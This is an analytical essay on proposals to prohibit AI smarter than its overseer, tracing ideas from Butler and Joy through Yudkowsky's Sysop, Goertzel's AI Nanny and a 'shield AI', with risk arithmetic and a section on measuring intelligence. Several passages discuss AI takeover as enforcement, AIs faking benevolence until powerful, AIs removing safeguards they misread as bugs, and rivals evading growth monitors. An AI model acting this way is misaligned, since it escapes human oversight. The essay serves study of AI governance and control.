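# Prohibiting AI smarter than its overseer: what a ban on superintelligence would require and cost

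## What does the proposal say, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are working towards it. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to ban it, at least until someone can show that it would be safe. The original form of this idea dates from around 2000, when a few writers expected the first superintelligence to take charge of the world and hoped that a good one would stop people from building a bad one.

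The rule is that nobody may create anything smarter than the enforcer without first proving it friendly. The enforcer is an AI in the original version and a government or coalition of states in the version now before lawmakers. "Smarter" is measured relative to the enforcer, so the limit depends on who applies the rule. If an AI does, the limit is that AI's own ability, which may be far above any human's. If governments do so on humanity's behalf, the limit is somewhere above human ability, and the rule prohibits superintelligence. Only a proof of friendliness lifts the ban, so what counts as a proof matters a great deal. Someone must also find violators and stop them, whether by prosecuting them, taking away their chips or, in the AI version, using whatever means a superhuman system has.

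The rule is addressed to everybody because building some AIs carefully would not make the rest safe. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of several hundred works, calls it a frequently forgotten point that a solution needs some mechanism to ensure that nearly all advanced AIs are safe, or at least unable to do considerable harm. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, from global solutions, which deal with every AI on Earth. Most proposals in the literature are local. The prohibition is global, and it does not help anyone build a good AI.

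### The vocabulary

Sotala and Yampolskiy use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program. They use this two-way split for simplicity and do not assume that real systems divide so cleanly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, formerly called the Singularity Institute. Its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* takes its working definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. MIRI concedes that "much" and "practically" are vague. That vagueness is a bigger problem in a criminal statute than in an FAQ.

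MIRI takes its definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Shane Legg, who defines it as a measure of how well an agent achieves its goals across many different environments. By that definition, an AI smarter than its overseer will tend to get its way when the two want different things, which is why the proposal draws the line at the overseer's level. That may not be the right place for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI no smarter than a person could still win any contest with a time limit if it thought twice as fast, and that AGIs could copy themselves and perhaps coordinate better than people do. A rule based only on intelligence would allow such systems unless "smarter" also covers speed and numbers.

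The rule is largely a response to fear of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a fast version of this a hard takeoff, meaning that machines gain effective control of the world within a few years or less. In a soft takeoff, people still have time to follow events and correct mistakes.

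Among the argument's critics in the survey, Drew McDermott objects that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. J. Storrs Hall thinks that an AI would gain more by specialising and trading than by working alone on itself, but he grants that a community of trading AIs could quickly surpass humans. The case for a ban in advance depends heavily on how this dispute is resolved. A hard takeoff leaves no time to react, so the enforcer has to act before anything smarter exists, whereas in a soft takeoff it could perhaps wait for signs of trouble.

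Friendly AI is AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good even if it modifies itself or builds a successor. The Singularity Institute described its aim as benevolent motivations that remain stable under self-improvement. Most researchers now say "aligned AI" and call the work of producing it "alignment". The newer term is a little looser, since some people also apply it to a system that faithfully does whatever its owner wants.

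"Provably friendly" is a far stronger demand. It requires a mathematical proof that the system meets a formal statement of friendliness, not just a good record in tests. MIRI argues that tests can't be relied on, because a weak AI with almost any goal could serve that goal better by faking benevolence until it was powerful. But a system could in principle be proved to meet the formal statement perfectly and still do harm, if the statement is flawed. MIRI's example is a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness, which might find it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

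A singleton, another of Bostrom's terms, is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any challenge to its control. It could be an AI or a world government. An enforcer that could stop everyone on Earth from building a banned AI would nearly be a singleton.

Training produces a model by having computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the model does well on its training material. Running a model means using it after it has been trained. Training is a single large expense, but each run is cheap, and anyone with a copy of the model and enough hardware can run it. A rule against creating a model therefore mainly restricts training.

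The usual measure of training is FLOP, floating-point operations, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. Chips, on the other hand, have a speed, and the common unit for comparing stocks of them is the H100-equivalent: the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, roughly 10^15 operations per second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on a thousand such chips would take

10^25 ÷ (10^3 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds,

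or about 116 days, if the chips ran at full speed, which in practice they do not. For scale, Sotala and Yampolskiy put the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 at 10^16 operations per second, ten H100s' worth on paper (supercomputer ratings use more precise arithmetic, so the comparison flatters the H100). Neither unit measures intelligence, and the computing needed for a given ability falls each year as methods improve.

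### Who enforces, and for how long

Turchin and colleagues put the two versions of the prohibition in separate classes. Under "One AI", the first superintelligence prevents the creation of any others. Under "No AI", states ban the technology or otherwise keep it from arriving. (Their remaining classes are a net of AIs that police one another, and humans who merge with AI.)

An AI could enforce the ban only after somebody had built a very capable friendly AI, which would require solving the hardest problem in the field first. Governments could start with the police and inspectors they have, but they lack global reach. Turchin and colleagues thought that only a powerful global government could make a ban work, and that a United Nations agency with the necessary powers would amount to a world government designed specifically to contain AI. The two approaches can also be combined. Sotala and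 Yampolskiy report a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that states might use machine inspectors with unlimited access to one another's secrets but able to communicate only treaty violations.

Bans also differ in how they end. A permanent ban never lets anyone proceed. A conditional ban holds until somebody meets a stated condition, and the burden of meeting it falls on whoever wants to build. A pause runs for a set period, after which work may resume whether or not anyone has learned anything. The prohibition as written is conditional, since it holds until someone proves a superintelligence friendly. If nobody can ever do that, the ban is permanent in practice, and people who think such a proof impossible are right to treat it as permanent. Some proposals leave the choice open. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Weng and colleagues, who considered outlawing AGI either permanently or until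 society had found ways to settle the conflict they foresaw between human and robot values.

### From Butler to the present bills

The earliest call for a ban that Sotala and Yampolskiy found is *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler published in The Press under the name Cellarius. Butler wanted "war to the death" against machines and the destruction of every one of them, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. He objected to human servitude. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey says he feared that machines would destroy humanity, but the letter doesn't predict that. It predicts that humans will become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and will probably live better for it, since the machines will depend on human care and have every reason to be kind. Butler also argued that if destroying all machines was impossible, the servitude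 had already begun.

The modern debate starts with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In a *Wired* article, Joy (2000) proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in mind, so his proposal would restrict research much more widely than a ban on one kind of machine. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons later extended. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so a country is safer if it never does the pioneering work. A trained model is closely comparable because it is expensive to make but easy to copy.

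Joy acknowledged that compliance would be hard to check. He wrote that the difficulty of verification is directly proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden from legitimate activity, and that the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He expected inspection on an unprecedented scale, in computer networks as well as buildings, and strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

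Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, shared much of Joy's alarm but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning broad fields would deprive the sick of treatments and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He also doubted that nanotechnology was a single thing that could be abandoned, since it resulted from a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology. He attributed the disagreement to granularity, and favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while the surrounding field continues. The phrase is usually dated to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he was already using it in this first reply.

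His examples in that reply came from nanotechnology, such as a ban on devices that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. He offered no equivalent for AI. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard noticed a similar gap in the book. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he complained that it treated the threats from genetics and nanotechnology in detail, with possible defences, but treated those from AI inadequately. A ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI alone is arguably the missing fine-grained proposal, provided that someone can define which systems it would prohibit.

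The following year, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version with an AI as enforcer. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he imagined a "Sysop", a friendly superintelligence that would act as an operating system for the solar system and keep anyone from launching a predatory one. He did not state the prohibition as a rule, though the scenario nearly implies one. He also rejected both regulation and relinquishment by humans. He objected that Joy's call for "us" to relinquish assumes a unity that humanity does not have, and that people united enough to do so could more easily end world hunger. He argued that as computing grew cheaper, AI would come within reach of non-compliant states, then factions, then a lone hacker, and that a ban would give the lead to whoever cared least about friendliness. He also did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly result and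 that a court could objectively check. Yudkowsky has since come to support an international ban.

Others took up the human version. Hibbard called for regulation from 2003. That year the environmental writer Bill McKibben argued for stopping AGI research and pointed to societies that had given up technologies before: China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently abandoned DDT and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and the gases had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. I think the point about substitutes is the strong one.

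The other replies show only that a renunciation can end after several centuries. This weakens the case for a permanent ban but hardly affects the case for one meant to last a few decades.

James Hughes, a sociologist, challenged Joy's central precedent, the renunciation of biological weapons. He argued that no country that gave up these weapons also gave up peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine research, and that none should have. With AGI, Hughes argued, there is no clear line between safe and dangerous research, and a country that outlaws the work will merely see it move abroad. Joy had already conceded most of the first point. They disagreed over whether the blurred line makes a ban unworkable or only expensive to police.

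In 2011 the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI that would hold back more powerful AI for a limited time. His proposal is closer to a pause enforced by an AI than to a permanent ban.

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that the relinquishment proposals were not viable as a class, because nobody had ever successfully relinquished a general, multi-use technology "for good" and they saw no theoretical reason to expect success in future. One advocate, Anthony Berglas, had proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but he later told them that he no longer thought this could prevent AGI.

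The words "for good" limit the verdict to proposals to give up all AGI permanently. The survey's authors generally supported regulation, because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. They counted as regulation a treaty proposed by Grant Wilson, which would require states to control research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern. A conditional ban on superintelligence alone falls somewhere between Wilson's treaty and the proposals they dismissed.

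In 2019, Turchin and colleagues wrote that few people argued for a global ban, because it was unfeasible under current conditions and would probably help only bad actors. They thought a spectacular accident might change this. In 2025, a public Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The bills of 2026 have now put such proposals before legislatures.

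## Why would a friendly AI forbid smarter rivals, and how would it stop them?

Those bills give governments the job of enforcing the ban. In the older version of the idea, a friendly AI decides to enforce it because it has worked out what will happen if people keep making superintelligences. Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in 2001, in a few pages of *Creating Friendly AI* about the Sysop, his imagined operating system for the solar system.

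Yudkowsky criticized Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* for never explaining why everyone has turned peaceful, since one aggressor is enough to start a war. In the novel, most of humanity lives as software in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. In Yudkowsky's scenario, every new superintelligence founds a polis, so that people can choose their own definition of friendliness and live under it. Most of the founders are good. Occasionally one is an "evil solipsist", which presumably torments whoever lives inside it and leaves everyone else alone. Eventually one is an aggressor, and it devours everyone who isn't protected by an existing superintelligence. In his example, the aggressor arrives fifteenth, after twelve good AIs and two solipsists. He compares this to turning over cards in a deck until the ace of spades appears.

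Better defences would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky thought that either attack or defence might have the advantage at the limit of technology, and he disliked both prospects. If attack wins, nobody is safe from the first aggressor. If defence wins, a ruling class inside an impregnable polis could create and torture trillions of victims while everyone outside could only watch. In both cases, the Sysop has to stop a bad AI before it matures and can't wait to punish it afterwards.

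It would do this by running underneath everything else. Communities could live by their own rules on top of it, and people who wanted to stay on Earth as ordinary humans could do so, but it would step in if anybody tried to create a mind in order to abuse it, even on a home computer. People who hated interference might never notice the Sysop until they tried to turn some lump of matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an error message. (Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy and expected the real thing to be stranger.)

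None of this forbids intelligence as such, but the Sysop can intervene only while it can see what a mind is doing and overpower it. A mind far more capable than the Sysop could escape its control. A Sysop that means to keep its guarantee therefore has reason, in effect, to prohibit any such mind unless it is sure of that mind's goals.

The programmers are not supposed to install any of this. Yudkowsky classed the Sysop as a subgoal, which the AI adopts because it predicts a better outcome and drops if that prediction fails. The reason for having a Sysop would disappear if someone showed that aggressors and walled-off torturers would never turn up, or that a Sysop would not help against them. He listed other findings that would have the same effect, including that no single entity can be trusted with power, and that people who loathe Sysops would suffer more from having one than the victims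 of evil polises would suffer without it. He called all of these factual statements. Another item on the list, that imposing any one underlying moral rule is unacceptable, is plainly a moral claim, which prediction could not settle.

He expected the AI to decide in favour. He argued that humans abuse power because they evolved to, and that an AI wouldn't inherit this tendency, so a friendly one should get as much power as it can as fast as it can. He said explicitly that this conclusion holds only if corruption by power is peculiar to humans. His argument is about outcomes and doesn't establish whether anyone should want to live under such a ruler.

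### How strong is the card-deck argument?

Yudkowsky put no numbers on the cards. Suppose that each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being bad, and that the chances are independent. The chance that *n* of them are all good is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one bad one is

1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 10% for ten AIs and 63% for a hundred. Making each AI safer buys time and nothing else. At a risk of 0.1% each, the 63% arrives at the thousandth AI.

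A Sysop would block later superintelligences, but as the first one, it is as likely to be bad as any other. If it is bad, nobody can stop it. On these numbers, the proposal therefore reduces the risk from 63% to 1%, provided that the Sysop holds off every later rival.

The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work here. Builders read the same papers and copy one another's methods. Suppose instead that everybody relies on one theory of friendliness. There is a 90% chance that the theory is sound and every AI built on it is good, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that spoils one AI in ten. Any single AI still carries a 1% risk, but the totals come out very differently:

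| Number of AIs | Chance of at least one bad AI, independent risks | Chance of at least one bad AI, shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 10% |

When AIs are built on a shared theory, the risk levels off, because after a few dozen good AIs the theory is very probably sound and the next AI is probably good too. But if the theory fails, many bad AIs get built.

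The 63% figure may also be too low. Yudkowsky expected cheap computing to put AI within everyone's reach, but he thought it would do little or nothing to reduce the skill needed to make AI friendly. If he is right, later builders will be less competent than early ones, and the hundredth project will be riskier than the first. He guessed that humanity might survive ten leading projects in competition, but not a hundred, in a world with so much computing power that crude methods work as well as careful design and whoever skips friendliness finishes first.

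The argument is most open to attack where the formula assumes that a single bad AI is enough to ruin everything. Turchin and colleagues describe a "net of AIs" whose combined intelligence far exceeds that of any rogue, so that the net can protect everybody. They name Elon Musk as the best-known backer of this approach. If a bad AI has to outweigh the good ones to win, adding more AIs can lower the risk instead of raising it. With eleven AIs of equal strength, each with an independent 10% chance of being bad, the chance that six or more are bad is about 0.03%. A lone enforcer built the same way would have a 10% chance of being bad, which is roughly three hundred times higher.

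Which of these calculations applies depends on who would win a fight between one newcomer and many incumbents. The incumbents have a head start and outnumber the newcomer. The newcomer may be willing to use any means, and if attack is much easier than defence, it may need to win only once. Nobody knows who would win, and Yudkowsky's "could go either way" is still a fair summary.

Collective defence doesn't help in his other case, the walled-off torturer. If walls are unbreakable, a thousand good AIs can't get into an evil polis any more than one can. The torturer is therefore a more robust argument for prevention than the aggressor, though a less vivid one. It is also harder to accept, because it depends on the idea that a duty to victims who do not yet exist could justify policing everybody.

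A shorter argument from online discussions of friendly AI appeals to the AI's own interest. An AI that lets other AIs arise will have to fight constantly for its survival and its goals, and will eventually lose. A sensible AI would therefore make itself a singleton at the start. Unfriendly AIs are as dangerous to other AIs as they are to people, and two AIs with different plans for the universe are in conflict even without ill will.

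The usual reply is that it depends on what the AI values. One that valued the existence of other minds would create them and trade with them. The defenders answered that an AI told to maximise the number of distinct intelligences might do best by destroying its serious rivals and filling the universe with slightly different, less intelligent ones. But they conceded that the AI's values matter, since taking over the world might not be worth it to a particular AI, or might break some rule it cared about, such as never striking first. This leaves a presumption that an AI with no values to the contrary has reason to prevent powerful rivals.

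The incumbent AI doesn't necessarily lose eventually. A constant risk in every fight would make defeat nearly certain, as with the cards. But if the incumbent keeps growing, so that its risk is 1% in the first fight, 0.5% in the next, and halves each time after that, the total risk over an endless series of fights stays below 2%. An AI can therefore tolerate challengers if it grows faster than they do.

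A contributor to the online discussion *How much friendliness is enough* points out that a merely non-lethal AI does nothing to prevent unfriendly ones. In another comment there, the writer says that designers of a friendly AI mainly intend it to take over the world, and calls this "utterly foolish", a paradox like warring for peace. Both remarks seem fair. Anyone who wants protection from unfriendly AIs has to accept something very like a takeover, or find another enforcer.

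### The AI Nanny

A decade after the Sysop, nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would reliably stay friendly. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, therefore proposed a less ambitious AI Nanny that would keep the planet under control while people worked on that problem. He wrote that the idea irritated him, and that it was odious in the same way as government, which is also necessary.

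His case has five premises:

1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will be less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would predictably bring about a good Singularity (the upheaval that follows once superhuman intelligence exists).
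5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technologies is undesirable.

Goertzel treated the last as a value judgement and the rest as empirical claims that were likely but not certain. His opening premise is compatible with restraining technology for two centuries because he meant that humans can't do the restraining. He thought that regulators were slow and unsophisticated, and that China and Russia would see a fantastic opportunity if the United States gave up AI. In his view, even Kurzweil's plan to give up only selected dangerous designs would need an AI Nanny to enforce it. Anyone who wants governments to enforce a ban has to show that he was wrong, at least about superintelligence.

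The Nanny's general intelligence would be above the human level, but "not too dramatically so". Goertzel compared the gap to the one between humans and apes. The Nanny would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, online and in the physical world, and it would control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Its designers would specify its goals explicitly, and it would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve those goals.

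Some of those goals restrain the Nanny itself. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It must listen with an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its instructions. Other goals are tasks, such as helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. The ban on smarter AI falls under a much wider mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. A new pathogen or a nanotechnological weapon could also threaten that ability.

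The goals could easily conflict. A strong majority might oppose shutting down a laboratory that promised a cure for cancer and was also, in the Nanny's judgement, a few months from building an AI smarter than itself. An actual Nanny would need a ranking of the mandate and the inhibition, which Goertzel's sketch doesn't provide. This isn't a great fault in the essay, since he was describing a class of systems and didn't claim to have a specification.

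The last mandate is to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel chose for convenience. The list requires only that the successor be more intelligent and does not mention friendliness or a proof of it, so the safety of the handover depends on what people learn before then. If they learned nothing, he suggested launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. If they solved the problem after 20 years, he thought they could put up with waiting another 180, although "within 200 years" would seem to allow an earlier handover. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny designed to hold off the Singularity forever. Whether any Nanny would give up control on time is part of the question of how long a ban can last.

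Goertzel thought there were alternatives to recklessness besides the Nanny. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness, but they denied that the only choices were holding back AGI or plunging into the unknown.

### Could it recognise something smarter than itself?

Goertzel himself answered this complaint by arguing that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, so its task would be like that of a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

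This is a reasonable answer for unaided human builders. The Nanny also has an advantage that the comparison leaves out. A rival has to pass through a stage when it is still stupid, so the Nanny never needs to defeat a finished superintelligence if it can spot the rival at that stage.

The comparison fails when the builders have strong AI of their own. The supervisor in the story oversees chimps who have only their own brains to work with. A rule that forbids only AI smarter than the enforcer permits AI up to the enforcer's own level, so the Nanny would soon be supervising people with many assistants nearly as able as itself, and some would be trying to hide what they were doing. The gap that matters is between the Nanny and the best team of humans and machines that the rule allows.

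So an enforcer that relies on being smarter than everyone it polices has to set the legal limit well below its own level, with a margin that allows for rivals' speed and number of copies as well as their ability. This changes the prohibition substantially, because it rules out many AIs that are less intelligent than the enforcer. It also requires a way to measure how far apart two minds are, which is a difficult problem.

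### Does a safe Nanny need friendly AI first?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, disputed the premise that an AI Nanny would be easier to build. According to Turchin and colleagues, they objected that making one safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

Goertzel's goals for the Nanny require its designers to solve several problems of friendly AI. They have to define what counts as a threatening technology without halting all of science. They have to get the Nanny to predict what a strong majority would oppose, and to mean by "oppose" what people mean by it. They also have to make sure that it accepts correction from people less clever than it is, and they have to get all of this right before they connect it to the robots. They do not, however, have to keep its goals fixed while it repeatedly rewrites itself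 into something vastly more intelligent.

Goertzel thought this was by far the hardest part. He found it wholly implausible that a Nanny could be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed friendly, citing the uncertainty of making anything massively more intelligent than oneself. He is surely right that a Nanny would be easier, but it could still be too hard to build safely. He conceded that specifying its goals precisely was a tough problem without a perfect solution, and that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to consider that it was misinterpreting things. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

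In 2011 he conceded that an AI might be much harder to turn into a Nanny if it closely copied the brain and its designers had only a weak grasp of its inner workings. He expected the first AGI to have goals that its designers could read and write, like his own OpenCog project, and he thought such a system would be fairly easy to turn into a Nanny. His concession matters more now because today's leading models, though not copies of brains, are enormous sets of numbers produced by training. Nobody writes a list of goals into them, so in this respect they are far closer to his hard case than his easy one.

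Goertzel also dismissed AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI will seek resources and power. He read it as an argument about evolution among equals, which would not apply to a Nanny that had no equals. This seems to be a misreading. Omohundro reasoned that resources help with nearly every goal, and that is true whether or not an AI has competitors.

Turchin and colleagues considered weaker versions of the Nanny that might be easier to control. The weakest is a surveillance network with little intelligence, which enforces a universal ban on self-improving systems. Next is an AI built by a large international project, which relies more on a great store of knowledge and recorded solutions than on quick thinking. (They also mention an "AI king", a human mind copied into a computer and run at high speed, and admit that this would be controversial.) The next level up is an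 AI police force made up of many narrow systems, and the strongest is Goertzel's Nanny, which they think would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. They hoped for a "Goldilocks" path, on which the Nanny is clever enough to control research but not too clever for people to control.

It is unclear whether such a path exists. The weakest systems also can't apply the prohibition as written, because a ban on anything smarter than a surveillance network would ban practically everything. They have to follow a fixed rule that someone else wrote, which makes them tools of whoever wrote it.

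### An enforcer that stands still

Another problem is that the world keeps learning while the Nanny may not make itself much smarter. Goertzel acknowledged this drawback and proposed accepting it for the 200 years. But the risk that somebody evades the Nanny accumulates each year, as the risk from the cards does. If the chance is 1% a year, the chance of at least one escape in 200 years is 87%. At 0.1% a year it is still 18%. The yearly chance should also rise over time, because people's tools improve while the Nanny stays much the same.

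The inhibition he proposes applies only to rapid changes in intelligence, so the Nanny could perhaps improve slowly and keep pace. Its designers would then have to ensure that its goals survived each improvement, which is the problem they had hoped to avoid.

Yudkowsky had already doubted that an intelligent system would put up with such a restriction for long. He favoured a "controlled ascent" for young AIs, in which the system stops improving itself until its programmers catch up. But he thought that past a certain level a safeguard works only if the AI understands its purpose, since otherwise the AI may take it for a bug in its own code and remove it. The purpose of a short delay is obvious, but he thought a permanent one was probably impossible to justify to any AI that reasoned properly, friendly or not. Even a temporary delay of two centuries is very long for a machine that thinks quickly.

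The Sysop, by contrast, stays ahead of its rivals by improving itself, but each improvement creates an AI smarter than the previous enforcer. Under its own rule, it would have to prove each new version friendly, so it can stay ahead only if such proofs are possible.

### The shield AI

The 2010 online essay *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* proposes a much simpler guard. "Foom" is slang for sudden, runaway self-improvement, and the essay considers a world in which AI improves itself quickly and then hits a limit. As an illustration, it imagines a supercomputer that jumps from 10^20 operations per second to 10^25. A full friendly AI of the kind Yudkowsky wanted might need 10^36, a hundred billion times more. Even without that much computing power, the supercomputer could take over cars, satellites and factories.

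The essay proposes a "shield AI" whose only purpose is to ensure that nothing seizes the world's computing resources until somebody has a friendly AI ready. It would search for AIs that seemed to be growing too powerful too quickly, and destroy them. It would have a "homeostatic function", a preference for keeping the world roughly as it is now, rather than a goal to maximise. It would also have orders never to control more than a set amount of each of several thousand kinds of resource. The essay accepts that nobody could prove such an AI friendly, but argues that it might still be a smaller risk than letting irresponsible people tinker with self-improving programs.

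Watching for growth has an advantage over comparing intelligence, because the shield doesn't have to determine whether a rival is smarter than itself. But it needs a measure of growth, which can be misleading. Yudkowsky had proposed a similar alarm inside a single AI. If a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day suddenly made 50,000, it would alert the programmers and shut down. He pointed out that counting improvements would miss a takeoff consisting of a few very good ones. A shield would miss such a takeoff too, and a rival could evade the shield by growing slowly.

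The cap on the shield's resources is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the shield against a rival, which has no cap. If a rival escapes notice until it controls more resources than the shield is allowed to use, the shield has lost unless it disobeys its orders.

People would eventually want to switch the shield off so that they could start the friendly AI. The essay warned that if the shield had come too close to the upper limit of what any AI can be, they might be unable to dismantle it even with every resource they had. One reader replied by asking whether anything short of a worldwide high-tech police state could prevent a small group from building an AI. Another rejected the shield because they hoped to become one of the AIs it would destroy.

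### Eyes, hands and the first move

All these designs focus mainly on the enforcer's mind. Some critics think the bigger problem is its sensors and actuators, the equipment it uses to find out what people are doing and make them stop. From the outside, a computer training a rival looks much like one forecasting the weather. To tell them apart, the enforcer must see inside machines in every country, even if their owners object. It must then be able to cut the power, take the machine or restrain the person, which even a clever program cannot do without equipment or people.

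Goertzel addressed this by assuming that the equipment would exist anyway. He said surveillance was advancing fast for ordinary commercial and political reasons, and cited David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which predicted that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. He may have been right about the cameras, but somebody would still have to connect them all to the Nanny.

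Yudkowsky expected the AI to build its own equipment. In his account, it develops nanotechnology as quickly as it can, turns itself into the Sysop, and sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines. Everyone can then choose to live as software, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay behind. He thought solving protein folding would be enough for the first step, because laboratories already made DNA and protein to order. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins very well, and no such nanotechnology has followed. This doesn't refute him, because predicting shapes is only part of what he had in mind, but it suggests that getting from a scientific solution to control of the physical world takes longer than he supposed.

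If the enforcer can't build its own means of watching and acting, it has to get them from people, by agreement or by force. Turchin and colleagues list the possible routes under the heading "one AI". An AI might earn a fortune, or become so good at finding agreements that suit everybody that nations ask it to settle their disputes. A superpower might build it and give it access to the state's existing secrets, money and weapons. It might not even need to improve itself if it was good enough at designing weapons or planning campaigns. They also take from the researcher Daniel Dewey a distinction between a proactive first AI, which would enforce the prohibition by attacking to prevent others from arising, and a reactive one, which would let others arise but limit the harm they can do.

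Such an AI would also be extremely dangerous to build. An AI created in the United States would have to stop one in China, which could be an act of war under international law. Turchin and colleagues think that a state facing such a threat might launch a nuclear strike to prevent the AI's creation. The strategist Herman Kahn had similarly argued that merely building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. If the rival AIs were already well advanced, they would resist, and people could be killed in the fighting or taken hostage. Even publishing the plan could do harm, because a government might classify the AI as a cyberweapon, which would make the safety research behind it secret.

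The first superintelligence may also not have time to stop its rivals. One of Goertzel's readers expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike, and saw no reason why the Nanny should be the strongest. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* argues that because researchers publish openly, other superintelligences will follow the first before it can stop them, including one that nobody has proved friendly. This depends on the speed of the takeoff. The first AI would have rivals in a soft takeoff, but after a very fast one it could be unchallengeable before anyone had copied it.

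Setting up a Nanny peacefully would avoid a war but require governments to cooperate. Goertzel granted that creating one would take either a unilateral seizure of power or more cooperation between the great powers than existed in 2011. He thought they would cooperate more easily once leaders saw the danger. Turchin and colleagues were less hopeful. They thought that creating a Nanny might require a world government, and that most countries would give up their sovereignty to one only if the risks were already highly visible, for instance after an AI-driven computer virus had wrecked infrastructure on a large scale. But governments that could agree to hand over their cameras, their robots and part of their sovereignty could probably also agree to stop building superintelligence, without having to build one first.

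## How could anyone tell that one system is smarter than another?

Governments that agreed on a ban would still need to know which AI systems it covers. Because the ban applies to AI smarter than its overseer, someone would have to compare the intelligence of the two, even though the AI may not have been built yet.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg's definition of intelligence, the one MIRI borrowed, has a mathematical version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of an agent π as

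Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

The agent π can be a person, an animal or a machine. All that matters is how it chooses its next action, given everything it has seen and done so far. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and numerical rewards, such as a chess game or a maze. The set E contains every environment a computer could simulate whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves the environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit description about one in a million.

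A high score requires doing well in many different environments. Legg and Hutter's example of a low scorer is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It excels in one fairly complicated environment and is useless in the rest, so it scores below a very simple program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats them. This ranking fits what most people mean by general intelligence.

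Nobody can calculate the score, because doing so requires finding K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. One could try short programs in turn, but some run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which. A search may therefore find shorter and shorter descriptions without ever confirming that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

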